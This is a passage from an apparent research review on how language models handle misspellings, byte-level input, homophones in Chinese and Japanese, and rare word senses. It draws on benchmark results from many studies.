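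Most of the other scores are close to guessing. With dropped characters, the token-based model's 30.7% is 5.7 points above chance, and the two-stage H-Net's 34.7% is 9.7 above. Both models had lost most of their ability to do the task, so the test is weak evidence of how they handle milder damage, such as a single typo. Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with their own version of H-Net in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*. Their H-Net scored 39.7% on text in all capitals, compared with 29.6% for a token-based model. On the other four kinds of damage, all scores were between 25.7% and 31.3%.

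Scores that measure robustness relative to clean accuracy can also mislead. Hwang and colleagues report a robustness score that matches the share of a model's margin over guessing that remains on damaged text. The plain byte-level model with 210 million parameters gets 36.9 and its token-based rival 20.2, yet their average accuracy on damaged text is almost the same, at 30.7% and 30.9%. The byte-level model kept a larger share mainly because it started with a smaller margin over guessing, with only 40.5% accuracy on clean HellaSwag questions.

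### How much the tokenizer matters

BLT and H-Net differ from ordinary models in both architecture and input, so they can't show the effect of the input alone. Altıntaş and colleagues' fourteen models are a better test because they differ only in their tokenizers. One of them uses the byte-level scheme of ByT5, an earlier Google model. The table shows the relative loss, which is the share of a model's clean accuracy that it loses.

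| Error | Byte-level model | Average of all fourteen | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, English | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| Typos, Turkish | 11% | 17% | 4% |
| Typos, Italian | 18% | 23% | 17% |
| Neighbouring keys, English | 19% | 18% | 5% |
| Neighbouring keys, Turkish | 13% | 24% | 13% |
| Deleted letters, English | 9% | 13% | 4% |
| Spelling mistakes, English | 6% | 14% | 6% |

The byte-level model coped well with English spelling mistakes and with Turkish, whose long words with many endings easily break into odd pieces, but it was no better than average on English typos. Small differences in the table mean little because the English part of the test has only about 28 questions for each kind of change, so one more wrong answer would raise the relative loss by about 4 points.

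The model that used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 tokens built only from English text, had the lowest average loss over all the kinds of change, at 17%, compared with 22% for the byte-level model. TokenMonster limits the number of ways a word can be split. For example, "hello" has the same token whether or not a space comes before it. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains the result, which would fit Jones and colleagues' finding that giving a word and its misspellings the same code makes a classifier harder to fool. Here too, the gain came with lower accuracy on clean questions, where the TokenMonster model scored 76%, the lowest of all the models, compared with an average of 84%.

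In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, using a larger model reduced the performance loss from noise (typos, missing spaces and the like) about as much as choosing the best tokenizer did. Across the fourteen tokenizers, the loss from English noise ranged from 10% to 19%. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the loss was 20% for a model with 300 million parameters, 15% for 1 billion and 9% for 7 billion. They conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than the size of the model. That may be true of their test as a whole, which includes unusual symbols and mathematical notation, but their results for noise don't support it.

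The comparison may also slightly disadvantage the byte-level model. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. In a separate check, the researchers trained four models on the same amount of text and found that the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness.

### Adding letters to ordinary tokens

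A model can also keep its tokens and receive some information about their letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* describes a way to do this that adds almost no computation. The model looks up the usual vector for a token, $e_{\text{tok}}$, and averages it with a vector built from the token's first 16 bytes:

$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e_{\text{tok}} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16} R_i\,e_{b_i}\right)$$

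Each byte value has its own learned vector $e_{b_i}$, which $R_i$ rotates by an amount that depends on the byte's position in the token. The constant $\alpha$ keeps the two halves about equally large. If a tokenizer splits "wiat" into "w" and "iat", the vector for "iat" now partly reflects the letters it shares with "wait", even if that token almost never appeared in the training data.

Models trained this way reached the same prediction error with about 8% less computation and data. The largest, with about 800 million parameters, counted the letters in a word correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for an ordinary model. Neither could spell a word backwards. Leaving out the letters' positions hardly affected the prediction error, so most of the improvement in prediction seems to come from knowing which letters a token contains. All these tests used correctly spelled text, so they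 don't show whether the method helps with typos. The model also still receives the letters grouped into the tokenizer's pieces.

### Speed, scaling and use

Byte-level models have become more competitive with token-based ones in 2026. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used improved training methods to train plain byte-level models, which don't group bytes into patches or chunks. These models predicted text better than token-based models with the same number of parameters, but the token-based models were always better when both kinds were trained with the same amount of computation.

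Much of the byte-level models' advantage at equal size therefore seems to come from the extra computation they do on longer sequences. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues ran the token-based models' layers four times over the same text, which closed most of the gap in prediction. They also found that a byte-level model develops something like tokens by itself. In its middle layers, attention concentrated near the ends of words, even in text without spaces. When the researchers made 7 of its 28 layers work on groups of about four bytes, without retraining it, the model did almost as well as before, while the same change made a token-based model much worse.

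Writing text is harder than reading it for a byte-level model, because the model normally produces one byte at a time and has to load its weights from memory at each step. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to reduce this memory traffic in BLT. In one, the small decoder predicts several bytes ahead, and the full model checks them all at once and keeps those before the first mistake. This lowered the estimated memory traffic by up to 77% without making the output worse. Another fills in whole blocks of bytes in parallel and lowered the estimate by up to 92%, with some loss of quality. These reductions are relative to the original BLT, so they don't show that it now writes as fast as a token-based model.

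Converting an existing model to read bytes can also make it less accurate. Pagnoni and colleagues built a Byte Latent Transformer around the trained layers of Llama 3.1 and trained it further. It scored 63.7% on a broad knowledge test, close to Llama 3.1's 66.3%, but 66.6% on easy science questions, compared with Llama 3.1's 83.4%.

Kallini and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that byte-level models had still seen "limited adoption". GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 all use tokens. One exception among widely used services is Perspective, which scores comments using a 2022 model that reads bytes. Because it only has to score comments, the slowness of writing byte by byte matters much less than it would for a chatbot. Perspective closes at the end of 2026.

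## Recovering a word from its homophone in Chinese and Japanese

Reading bytes can help a model recover "wait" from "wiat", but not from "weight", because "weight" is spelled correctly. To correct "weight", a reader needs the context and must know which other words sound the same.

Noisy-channel inference can be used to calculate how strongly the context must favor another word before a reader should assume an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who mean "wait" write "weight" once in 1,000 times, and that people who mean "weight" nearly always write it correctly. A reader should then assume an error only if the rest of the sentence makes "wait" more than 1,000 times as likely as "weight". An ideal reader may well correct "How long is the weight at the bank?" but would miss the error in "The weight was too much for him", because the context doesn't favor "wait" strongly enough.

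Chinese has far more homophones than English. Standard Mandarin has about 1,300 different syllables, counting tones, while the official list of characters has 8,105, or about six per syllable. Most words have two or more characters, which prevents many confusions but not all. Zheng and Zhou (*What If Chinese Were Latinized?*, 2026) give the example of "quán lì", which can mean "rights", "power" or "with full effort". They matched a vocabulary of Chinese tokens with one written in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters. About a fifth of the roughly 40,000 matched Chinese tokens shared their pinyin with at least one other token.

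### Typing by sound

Many people type Chinese by entering pinyin and choosing the word they want from a list. They usually leave out the tones, which creates more ambiguity. "Chezhan", for example, could be "chē zhàn" (a station) or "chē zhǎn" (an auto show). Japanese writers commonly type Latin letters, which software turns into syllable signs and then, where appropriate, into Chinese characters. "Kikaigakushuu" should become 機械学習, "machine learning", but can also become 機会学習, "learning opportunities", according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*.

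A writer who accepts the wrong suggestion has made a conversion error, even though every character is a proper one.

### Human readers and homophones

People link words by sound so readily that they sometimes mistake a word for its homophone. In *A ROWS is a ROSE* (Van Orden, 1987), people decided whether a word belonged to a category. They made more mistakes when the word sounded like a real member, such as "hare" (hair) for a part of the human body. *Word Identification in Reading Proceeds From Spelling to Sound to Meaning* (Van Orden, Johnston and Hale, 1988) found the same effect with invented words, such as "sute" for an article of clothing. "Sute" has no meaning of its own, so readers seem to have reached "suit" through its sound.

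Later work limited the claim. Jared (1990), in *The Use of Phonological Information in Skilled Silent Reading*, found that readers mistook "flee", which sounds like "flea", for a living thing more often than the similarly spelled "flex", but only some homophone pairs showed this effect. *When a ROWS is a ROSE* (1994) reports a larger effect when the two homophones were spelled more alike, so a word's spelling matters as well as its sound.

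For Chinese readers, how a character looks seems to matter more than how it sounds. In *The role of orthographic and phonological processing during reading Chinese sentences*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tracked the eye movements of 32 young adults without telling them that some sentences contained errors. For example, they replaced the first character of 项链 ("necklace"), pronounced xiàng, with either 顶 (dǐng), which looks similar, or 像, which sounds the same but looks different. Homophones disrupted reading more than look-alikes, both when readers first looked at the word and in total reading time, but participants still answered 98% of the comprehension questions correctly.

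The experiment had no replacement that differed in both sound and shape, so it can't show whether the right sound helped readers. But it shows that a conversion error can slow a Chinese reader more than a look-alike error, even though the reader still understands the sentence.

### Idioms and puns in Phun-Bench

In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) tested how well eight language models from 2024 and 2025 use the sounds of Chinese words. They ran one model, Qwen3-8B, both with and without reasoning. They first checked that the models knew how to pronounce individual characters. For characters of medium frequency, GPT-4o gave the right pinyin 99% of the time, compared with 72% for human participants.

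In the idiom test, a program replaced each character in 1,098 common four-character idioms with a homophone, and the model had to recover the original. The idiom 身临其境 (shēn lín qí jìng), "to feel as if one were there", became 呻鳞骑竟, which is pronounced the same but reads roughly as "groan, fish scale, ride, finally". An English equivalent would be recovering "right here" from "write hear".

The pun test used 1,684 sentences. The model had to find the pun word and then give the ordinary expression it sounds like. In one example from Yue and colleagues' prompts, someone steps on Descartes' foot, and Descartes doesn't mind because he is a 恕学家, a "scholar of forgiveness", which sounds exactly like 数学家, "mathematician".

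| Model | Idiom recovered | Pun word found | Intended expression recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 0.7% | 90.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 15.2% | 95.7% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 56.3% | 94.4% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 61.8% | 97.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2025 version) | 66.4% | 98.0% | 78.2% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning (2025) | 80.7% | 98.0% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning (2025) | 97.7% | 99.0% | 81.3% |

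Three Chinese undergraduates, who shared 100 examples from each test, got nearly all of them right. Most of the models were far behind, though this is a small human sample. The models had little trouble finding the pun word, probably because "scholar of forgiveness" is an odd phrase. They did much worse at recovering "mathematician", which requires knowing how the words sound.

### From word to sound to word

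The models had most of the knowledge they needed for the idiom test. To show this, Yue and colleagues divided the task into two steps and tested each separately. In one test, the model wrote the pinyin for the altered idiom. In the other, it received the correct pinyin and had to name the idiom. Multiplying the two success rates estimates how often a model would succeed by going through the pronunciation:

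$$P(\text{pinyin} \mid \text{homophone}) \times P(\text{idiom} \mid \text{pinyin})$$

| Model | Homophone to pinyin | Pinyin to idiom | Both steps, estimated | Homophone directly to idiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.9% | 41.9% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.6% | 79.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 95.5% | 95.4% | 91.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 94.6% | 94.2% | 61.8% |
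| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |

Llama 3.2 3B mostly failed to write the pronunciation. The other models could do both steps, but all except DeepSeek-R1 often failed to go directly from the altered idiom to the original. The estimate assumes that failures in the two steps are unrelated, but this assumption has little effect. Even if Qwen3-8B never failed both steps on the same idiom, it would still get both right at least 78% of the time.

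Reasoning narrows the gap because the model can write down the pinyin before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B both do this in the examples that Yue and colleagues print. But in one case, Qwen3-8B correctly transcribed an altered idiom as "àn bù jiù bān", then wrote it as 安步就班, which is not an idiom, and made up a meaning for it. The right answer was 按部就班, "to follow the usual steps".

For the puns, recovering the intended expression from pinyin was harder. GPT-4o succeeded 86.8% of the time and Qwen3-8B 59.1%, though neither model was given the sentence in this step.

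### The explanation from training text

Yue and colleagues attribute the weak direct links between homophones to pretraining text. A word often occurs near its pinyin, for instance in dictionaries and language lessons, but hardly ever near a meaningless string of characters that sounds the same. A model therefore learns to map words to pronunciations and pronunciations to words, but has few examples from which to learn direct links between homophones.

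Results were mixed in a further test, in which the models had to name five characters that sound the same as a given one. For three of the nine model settings, including DeepSeek-R1, the direct route did better than the two-step estimate. Yue and colleagues suggest that dictionaries list such characters together, so a model can memorise the groups. That would fit their explanation, but they did not count how often either kind of pairing occurs in any model's training text.

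The poor direct results may have other causes. The characters in an altered idiom have their own meanings, which may mislead a model, while pinyin has no such meanings. A model that must answer at once also has to work out the pronunciation and the idiom without writing out intermediate steps. A better test of the training-text explanation would be to train two otherwise identical models, adding homophone spellings of some idioms to the training text of only one. If the explanation is right, that model should improve most on those idioms.

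The tasks in Phun-Bench are also harder than correcting an ordinary conversion error. The idioms have four wrong characters and no surrounding sentence, and the puns are written so that the wrong word fits too. In everyday text, most of the sentence usually helps identify the intended word.

### Conversion errors in Japanese questions

Homophone errors do little harm when the rest of a question is intact. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* tested eleven models, with 0.5 billion to 20 billion parameters, on 384 multiple-choice questions about academic knowledge, common sense and Japanese culture. The researchers altered about 10% of the eligible words or characters in each question and left the answer options unchanged.

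| Change | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 60.9% |
| Homophone | "sanka" becomes 酸化 (oxidation) instead of 参加 (participation) | 60.5% |
| Keys swapped | "sanka" becomes "sanak", converted to 三亜k | 56.2% |
| Wrong key | "tango" (word) becomes "hango", converted to 派n後 | 54.2% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | "minecraft" becomes みねcらft | 60.9% |
| Full-width letters and digits | "AI" becomes ＡＩ | 61.0% |

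Replacing words with homophones lowered scores by 0.4 points on average, or one or two questions out of 384, and no model's score fell by more than 1.3 points. One question asked which Nintendo console had an eight-button controller "as of 2024". The altered version replaced 現在 ("currently") with 原罪 ("original sin"), both pronounced "genzai". The model still answered correctly because "2024", "Nintendo" and "controller" gave it enough context.

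Pressing a wrong key did far more damage than a homophone error because it changes the sound before the software converts it to characters. The software then picks characters to match the wrong sound, so one slip can replace a whole word with nonsense. A homophone error preserves the sound and leaves a real word on the page.

The test may make homophone errors seem milder than they are. The researchers took the replacements from a fixed list of word groups, and some words in a group have similar meanings. For example, 回答 and 解答 (both "kaitō") mean "reply" and "solution", so swapping them hardly changes a question. The test also did not check whether the models worked out the intended word, or whether people would have noticed the error. Its result still agrees with Joshi and colleagues' finding that homophones usually did limited damage in English medical tasks.

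### Sound-based ambiguity and puns in English

English spelling gives clues to pronunciation, but small models still struggle with tasks that depend on sound. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) asked four models with about 7 billion parameters whether sentences were ambiguous. The test included 208 sentences based on similar sounds, such as "ice cream" and "I scream". Only 16 of these were originals, and the rest were versions with one important word changed.

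| Model | Accuracy on sound-based sentences |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 | 69.7% |
| Mistral | 64.7% |
| Gemma | 24.7% |

These scores are a weaker measure of the models' knowledge of sound than they seem, because most of the sentences were unambiguous and the models tended to answer "yes". Gemma answered "yes" almost every time on a related set of sentences. If it did the same here, about a quarter of the sentences were ambiguous, and a model that always answered "no" would score about 75%, close to Qwen2.5's score.

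Puns are a better test, because the model has to produce a particular word. *PunGraph* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a sentence and its pun word, and asked for the word it sounds like. For "sail" in "The boating store had its best sail ever", the answer is "sale". On an established collection of 1,098 such puns, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 79.5 and Qwen2.5-7B had 37.5. Many of Qwen2.5's wrong answers did not sound much like the pun word, so it apparently chose words that suited the sentence and neglected the sound.

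### Supplying the pronunciation

As a remedy, Su and colleagues looked up candidates in a network of 46,208 English words linked by similar pronunciation. They built the network mainly from a pronunciation dictionary. The model then chose the candidate that best fitted the sentence.

| Model | F1 alone | F1 with candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 37.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 74.1 | 79.9 |
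| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 73.8 | 83.4 |

Part of the gain may come from giving the model a second attempt. Su and colleagues used the candidates only for answers they had first classed as incorrect. They describe identifying these as answers that sounded too different from the pun word, which requires no answer key, but it isn't entirely clear whether they also used the key. If they did, the method could turn wrong answers into right ones but never the reverse. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 puns right, then guesses 12 of the other 60 correctly on a second try. Its score would rise to 52 even if the candidates gave it no useful information about sound.

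The dictionary still helped, since removing the links based on it lowered Qwen2.5's score with candidates from 59.2 to 46.8. Most of the remaining errors with the full network came from choosing the wrong candidate, and the right word was missing from the list in only 19% of them. Once a model has a list of words that sound right, its main difficulty is using context to choose among them.

A simple way to give a model the sound of a Chinese word is to write the word in pinyin, its romanized spelling. When Yue and colleagues asked which of four words sounded most like another, the models generally did better with pinyin than with characters. The three human participants did worse with pinyin, and two of them complained that it was hard to read. Speech input also helped the models, but the one audio model whose reasoning the researchers inspected often transcribed the recording and compared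 the pinyin, so it may still have relied mostly on text.

Pinyin seems to work better as an addition to characters than as a replacement. ChineseBERT, a 2021 model, combines each character with its pinyin and visual shape. To test pinyin without characters, Zheng and Zhou trained small models on Chinese Wikipedia, some on the original text and others on the same text in pinyin with tone marks. The models then had to choose between the right word and one whose pinyin differed only in tone, such as "station" and "auto show".

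In 229 of the 1,000 pairs, even the tones were the same, so the two words were identical in pinyin and no pinyin model could have told them apart. On the remaining pairs, the character models chose correctly 96.1% of the time and the pinyin models 88.9%. If the pinyin models guessed on the identical pairs, they would get about 80% right overall. Training the pinyin models on as much source text as the character models did not close the gap. They also did worse when the wrong word was a random one that sounded different, but by less (93.9% against 98.6%), so homophones explain only part of their disadvantage.

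Speech recognisers also have to choose between characters that sound the same. *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a training method that teaches a recogniser more about how sounds correspond to writing. With this training, a larger share of the wrong characters had the right sound in all fifteen Mandarin and Japanese comparisons. That share can rise because other errors become rarer, so homophone errors may not have become more common.

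## Homonyms used in their rare senses

In "The final shot was delayed due to instability in the upper-stage ignition sequence", the word "shot" has an uncommon meaning, an attempt to launch a rocket. A reader who knows that rockets have stages will probably see this at once. *BALANCER* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026) uses the sentence to show how a language model might wrongly choose the more common sense, the firing of a weapon.

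The senses of "shot" are related, so it is not strictly a homonym like "bank". Tests of word sense disambiguation usually include both kinds of word, since the task is the same for both.

### Choosing a sense from a dictionary

A test needs a fixed list of each word's meanings, called a sense inventory. English tests mostly use WordNet, a large lexical database. Experts label words in real sentences with WordNet senses, and the system has to choose the same senses. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I heard parts of the building above my head cracking". The model chooses between four definitions of "building": a structure with a roof and walls, the act of constructing something, the construction business, and the people inside a building.

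The usual baseline ignores the sentence and picks the word's most frequent sense in SemCor, a collection of texts with about 226,000 labelled words. If a system can't beat this baseline, its score is no evidence that it uses context. Of the sixteen language models that Meconi and colleagues tested, only the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B (2024), failed to beat the baseline on their main test.

### How an average hides the rare sense

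In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 uses of "bank", 950 are about money and 50 are about rivers. The table compares the baseline with a classifier that uses the surrounding sentence.

| Method | Money sense right | River sense right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose money | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 95% |
| Use the context | 905 of 950 | 45 of 50 | 95% |

The two methods have the same overall accuracy, although the first never gets the river sense right and the second gets it right 90% of the time. Averaging the accuracy for the two senses would show the difference (50% against 93%), but most tests report overall accuracy instead.

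Skewed text can produce the bias in two ways. First, a model learns how frequent each sense is. In the example, the odds before reading the sentence are 19 to 1 in favour of money. If the other words are ten times as likely with the river sense, the odds are still 19 to 10, so money remains the better guess. Preferring the more frequent sense is therefore reasonable when the context is weak. Second, and more harmfully, a model with only 50 river examples has less opportunity to learn which words indicate a river, so it may underestimate evidence that should be decisive. Training does little to correct this, because a given improvement on every money example lowers the total error 19 times as much as the same improvement on every river example.

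### Scores on ordinary and hard sentences

Meconi and colleagues' main test set has 4,917 labelled words. Two smaller sets are harder. HardEN has 476 items from the main set that earlier systems trained specially for this task all got wrong. 42D has 370 items with rare or specialised senses from 42 subject areas. The table compares GPT-4o with ConSeC, one of the best specialised systems. The scores are F1, which equals accuracy when a system answers every item. The third column is estimated from the other figures.

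| System | Main set | Main set without the hard items | HardEN | 42D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 82.3 | about 86 | 45.6 | 76.8 |
| ConSeC (2021) | 83.0 | about 91 | 7.4 | 56.6 |

GPT-4o and ConSeC score nearly the same on the main set, but ConSeC does better on the easier items and much worse on the hard ones. ConSeC's score on hardEN is weak evidence that GPT-4o handles unusual senses better, because that set was chosen from items that systems like ConSeC got wrong. The 20-point difference on 42D is better evidence. GPT-4o also scored 84.3 on a new set of news sentences, so its results probably did not come from having seen the test answers in training.

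GPT-4o's mistakes vary in seriousness. In a sentence about "five men and women" pulling bell ropes, it took "men" to mean human beings in general rather than adult males, which hardly affects the meaning. But in a sentence where a stranger "started to cross the street", it took "started" to mean "jumped in surprise".

Meconi and colleagues also gave 400 random items from the main set to an expert in word meaning, who scored 91.25, compared with 82.5 for GPT-4o. The human score comes from one specialist, so it doesn't show how well ordinary readers would do.

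### Newer models and disputed labels

The best models of 2026 do much better than GPT-4o. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, tested 57 models on a corrected version of the main set, and the best reached 95.6%. The researchers had changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, based on three professional lexicographers' review of 363 suspicious items.

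Most of the improvement can't be due to better labels. GPT-4o's best score on the old labels was 83.2%, or about 4,091 right answers, with three worked examples in the prompt. It would have scored only 88.5% on the corrected set even if every changed label had turned one of its errors into a right answer and every removed item had been an error. However, the corrections slightly favour language models, because the reviewers saw only items on which versions of GPT-5.5 (2026) disagreed with the old label.

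The reviewers also often disagreed with each other, and all three chose the same sense for only 124 of the 363 items. Some of WordNet's distinctions are very fine. For example, it separates "however" meaning "despite anything to the contrary" from "however" meaning "by contrast". When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy rose. A top model's accuracy on the hard items was then within the range of the experts' agreement with each other, but it was significantly below that range when WordNet's full list of senses was used.

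Many of the remaining errors may therefore concern distinctions that most readers would never notice. But a model can have a high average score and often miss rare senses. If 10% of the words in a test were used in a rare sense and a model got all the others right, it could miss 44% of the rare ones and still score 95.6%.

### "May" and "must"

If frequency causes the errors, a model's preferences should follow how often each sense occurs. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) tested this with "may" and "must" in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*. "Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex is required to be there or that the speaker has concluded Alex is there. In studies of mostly written American English, "may" expressed possibility 83% of the time and permission or ability otherwise. "Must" expressed obligation 84% of the time and a conclusion otherwise.

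For each sense of "may" and "must", the researchers averaged a model's vectors for the word over labelled examples. They then checked which average a new example was closer to. The table shows accuracy on single sentences from film subtitles and the European Parliament.

| Model | "May": possibility (common) | "May": permission (rare) | "Must": obligation (common) | "Must": conclusion (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
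| GPT-2 (2019) | 99% | 26% | 99% | 8% |
| Pythia 6.9B (2023) | 99% | 27% | 98% | 19% |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 99% | 95% | 95% | 87% |

GPT-2 and Pythia almost always favoured a word's common meaning, partly because they use only the words to its left. In "He must be tired", their vector for "must" reflects little more than "He", while RoBERTa, a bidirectional encoder, also uses "be tired". The bias appeared mainly when GPT-2 and Pythia had little context. When an earlier sentence made the meaning clear, they scored 90% to 100% on all four meanings.

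The evidence for a link to training text is indirect, because the frequencies come from studies of other collections of text. Labelling every "may" and "must" in the models' own training text would take too much work. The pattern is reversed in speech to young children, where "may" more often expresses permission and "must" more often expresses a conclusion. But models trained on about 5 million words of such speech did not consistently show the reversed preference, perhaps because the training text contained too few examples. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in the proportions of the senses.

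### Similar vectors, different predictions

Başar and colleagues inferred a model's choice of sense partly from the similarity of its vectors. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, give a reason to be careful with this method. They tested three models on pairs of sentences that use a word in different senses, such as "mouse" for the animal and for the computer device. At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two vectors and how much the next-word predictions differed.

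| Model | Distance, early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (2019) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (2024) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the vectors moved apart in the middle layers and then partly together again, while the predictions kept diverging and differed most in the late layers. When the researchers swapped the two vectors at a late layer, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next words matched those for the other sentence, so the vectors still contained the information that separated the predictions. A large effect is partly to be expected, because a late swap leaves few layers to change the result.

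A search engine that compares late-layer vectors could therefore treat two senses as similar even though the model's predictions distinguish them. But the measured distances may not reflect word sense alone. One pair contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with a sentence about depositing money. In the first sentence, "river" comes too late to affect the vector for "bank". Scott and colleagues found that, in Llama, a word's vectors differed much less between two orderings of the same sentence, but a closer comparison would use different sentences in which the word has the same sense.

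### One spelling, two languages

The English word "gift" means a present, but the German "Gift" means poison. Such words are homographs across languages. In *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025) asked five models whether an English word and a French, German or Spanish word had the same meaning. When the two words were spelled identically but differed in meaning, four models were right less than 10% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The fifth, BLOOMZ (2022), was nearly always right on these pairs, but only because it answered "different" to almost everything.

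These pairs came without a sentence, so the models had to recall both meanings. Another test added context by putting a word from one language into a sentence in another. In "She bought a colorful 'balón' for her child", the Spanish word means "ball" but resembles the English "balloon". An answer counted as corrected if the model chose the meaning the original sentence was written for, here "balloon".

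This test covered only Llama 3.1 8B (2024), because people had to interpret the answers. For English words in foreign sentences, the model kept the English meaning and ignored the context in 51% of cases. For foreign words in English sentences, it ignored the context in 24% of cases for French, 27% for Spanish and 28% for German. This difference is consistent with a model trained mostly on English text, although the test did not measure frequency.

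Keeping the word's own meaning can be reasonable. A child can have a colourful ball, and a bilingual writer might well use "balón", Spanish for "ball", in an English sentence. Correcting it to "balloon" is easier to justify when the "balón" floats into the sky, and the model did correct more often when the sentence pointed clearly to one meaning.

Tanwar and colleagues did not test people on these sentences, but they cite a 2005 experiment in which German speakers read English sentences ending in such a word and then decided whether another string of letters was a real word. The German speakers responded more slowly when that string was a word related to the German meaning, and watching a German film beforehand increased this delay. Bilingual readers therefore don't fully suppress their other language, even when the whole sentence is in English.

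### Supplying definitions

The simplest remedy is to give the model a list of definitions, and the WordNet tests already include one. Philippov and colleagues describe their scores as upper limits because a model in ordinary use has to identify the possible senses itself.

Listing a word's definitions in the prompt can also introduce problems. WordNet orders senses by estimated frequency, so if a prompt keeps that order, a model that favours the first option will do well on common senses and badly on rare ones. When Meconi and colleagues shuffled the definitions, average accuracy fell, most of all for Llama 3.2 1B. A list also forces the model to choose between nearly identical senses. When the better models explained a word's meaning freely instead, human judges rated up to 98% of their explanations correct, though a free explanation is easier to get right because it can leave fine distinctions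 open.

Most languages lack a complete list of word senses. According to Ciletti (2026), in *Inspicio*, the largest multilingual test covers only eighteen languages, all modern. For Latin and Ancient Greek, Ciletti had a language model translate the sentence and write possible English definitions, then searched the English WordNet for similar definitions. In the best version, the first 50 results included the right sense for 96% of a set of perception verbs, but the final sense still had to be chosen from those results.

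### Examples for every sense

BALANCER gives a model equal evidence for each sense before it decides, in four steps.

1. A language model removes senses that clearly contradict the sentence and keeps doubtful ones.
2. It searches dictionaries and other websites for two example sentences for each remaining sense.
3. It checks the examples and replaces missing or wrong ones, in at most two rounds.
4. A second model, without web access, reads the definitions and examples and chooses a sense.

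For a sentence about living fish, the first step narrowed six senses of "living" to two, "still in existence" and "still in active use" (e.g. "living languages"). The final model correctly chose "still in existence".

| Final model | 42D, alone | 42D, with BALANCER | HardEN, alone | HardEN, with BALANCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 76.8 | 86.0 | 45.6 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 74.6 | 83.3 | 39.5 | 67.0 |
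| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 47.1 | 75.8 | 34.2 | 57.5 |

With BALANCER, the small Qwen model nearly matched GPT-4o without it on 42D and beat it on hardEN. Adding BALANCER to GPT-4o produced about 34 more correct answers out of 370 on 42D.

Simply adding examples can lower a model's score. When Sumanathilaka and colleagues gave GPT-4o unequal numbers of examples from existing labelled data, it scored 70.3 on 42D, lower than with no examples. It scored 74.3 with unchecked examples from the web, some of which did not even contain the word. Checking the examples evidently matters, but no version combined checked examples with unequal numbers, so the benefit of equal numbers alone is uncertain.

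The method costs about £21 per thousand ambiguous words, which is a lot for a service that processes long documents. Its first step removed the right sense in up to 8% of English cases, although the final model would usually have missed those anyway.

A short reminder in the prompt takes little effort, but its effect varies between models. In *Simplifications are Absolutists*, Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025) asked models to define ambiguous words without context. They counted an answer as complete if it gave every main meaning, mentioned that there were others or asked for context. GPT-4o mini (2024) gave complete answers 78% of the time in ordinary language, but only 1% of the time when asked to explain the word as if to a five-year-old. For "bat", a simplified answer mentioned only the animal. Adding a reminder that some words have more than one meaning raised Llama 4 Maverick's (2025)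 share of complete answers by 51 percentage points in explanations for a five-year-old and by 16 points in ordinary language. But the same reminder lowered GPT-4o mini's share in ordinary language by 17 points.

### Fine-tuning and its side effects

Fine-tuning on labelled examples can make a model worse at rare senses even when its average score improves. Sumanathilaka and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on SemCor and on FEWS, a collection based on Wiktionary that includes many less common words. The table shows their scores before and after fine-tuning.

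| Model | Ordinary set | HardEN | 42D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 66.1 → 76.2 | 34.2 → 10.4 | 47.1 → 23.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 72.8 → 76.2 | 34.5 → 12.6 | 62.9 → 29.9 |
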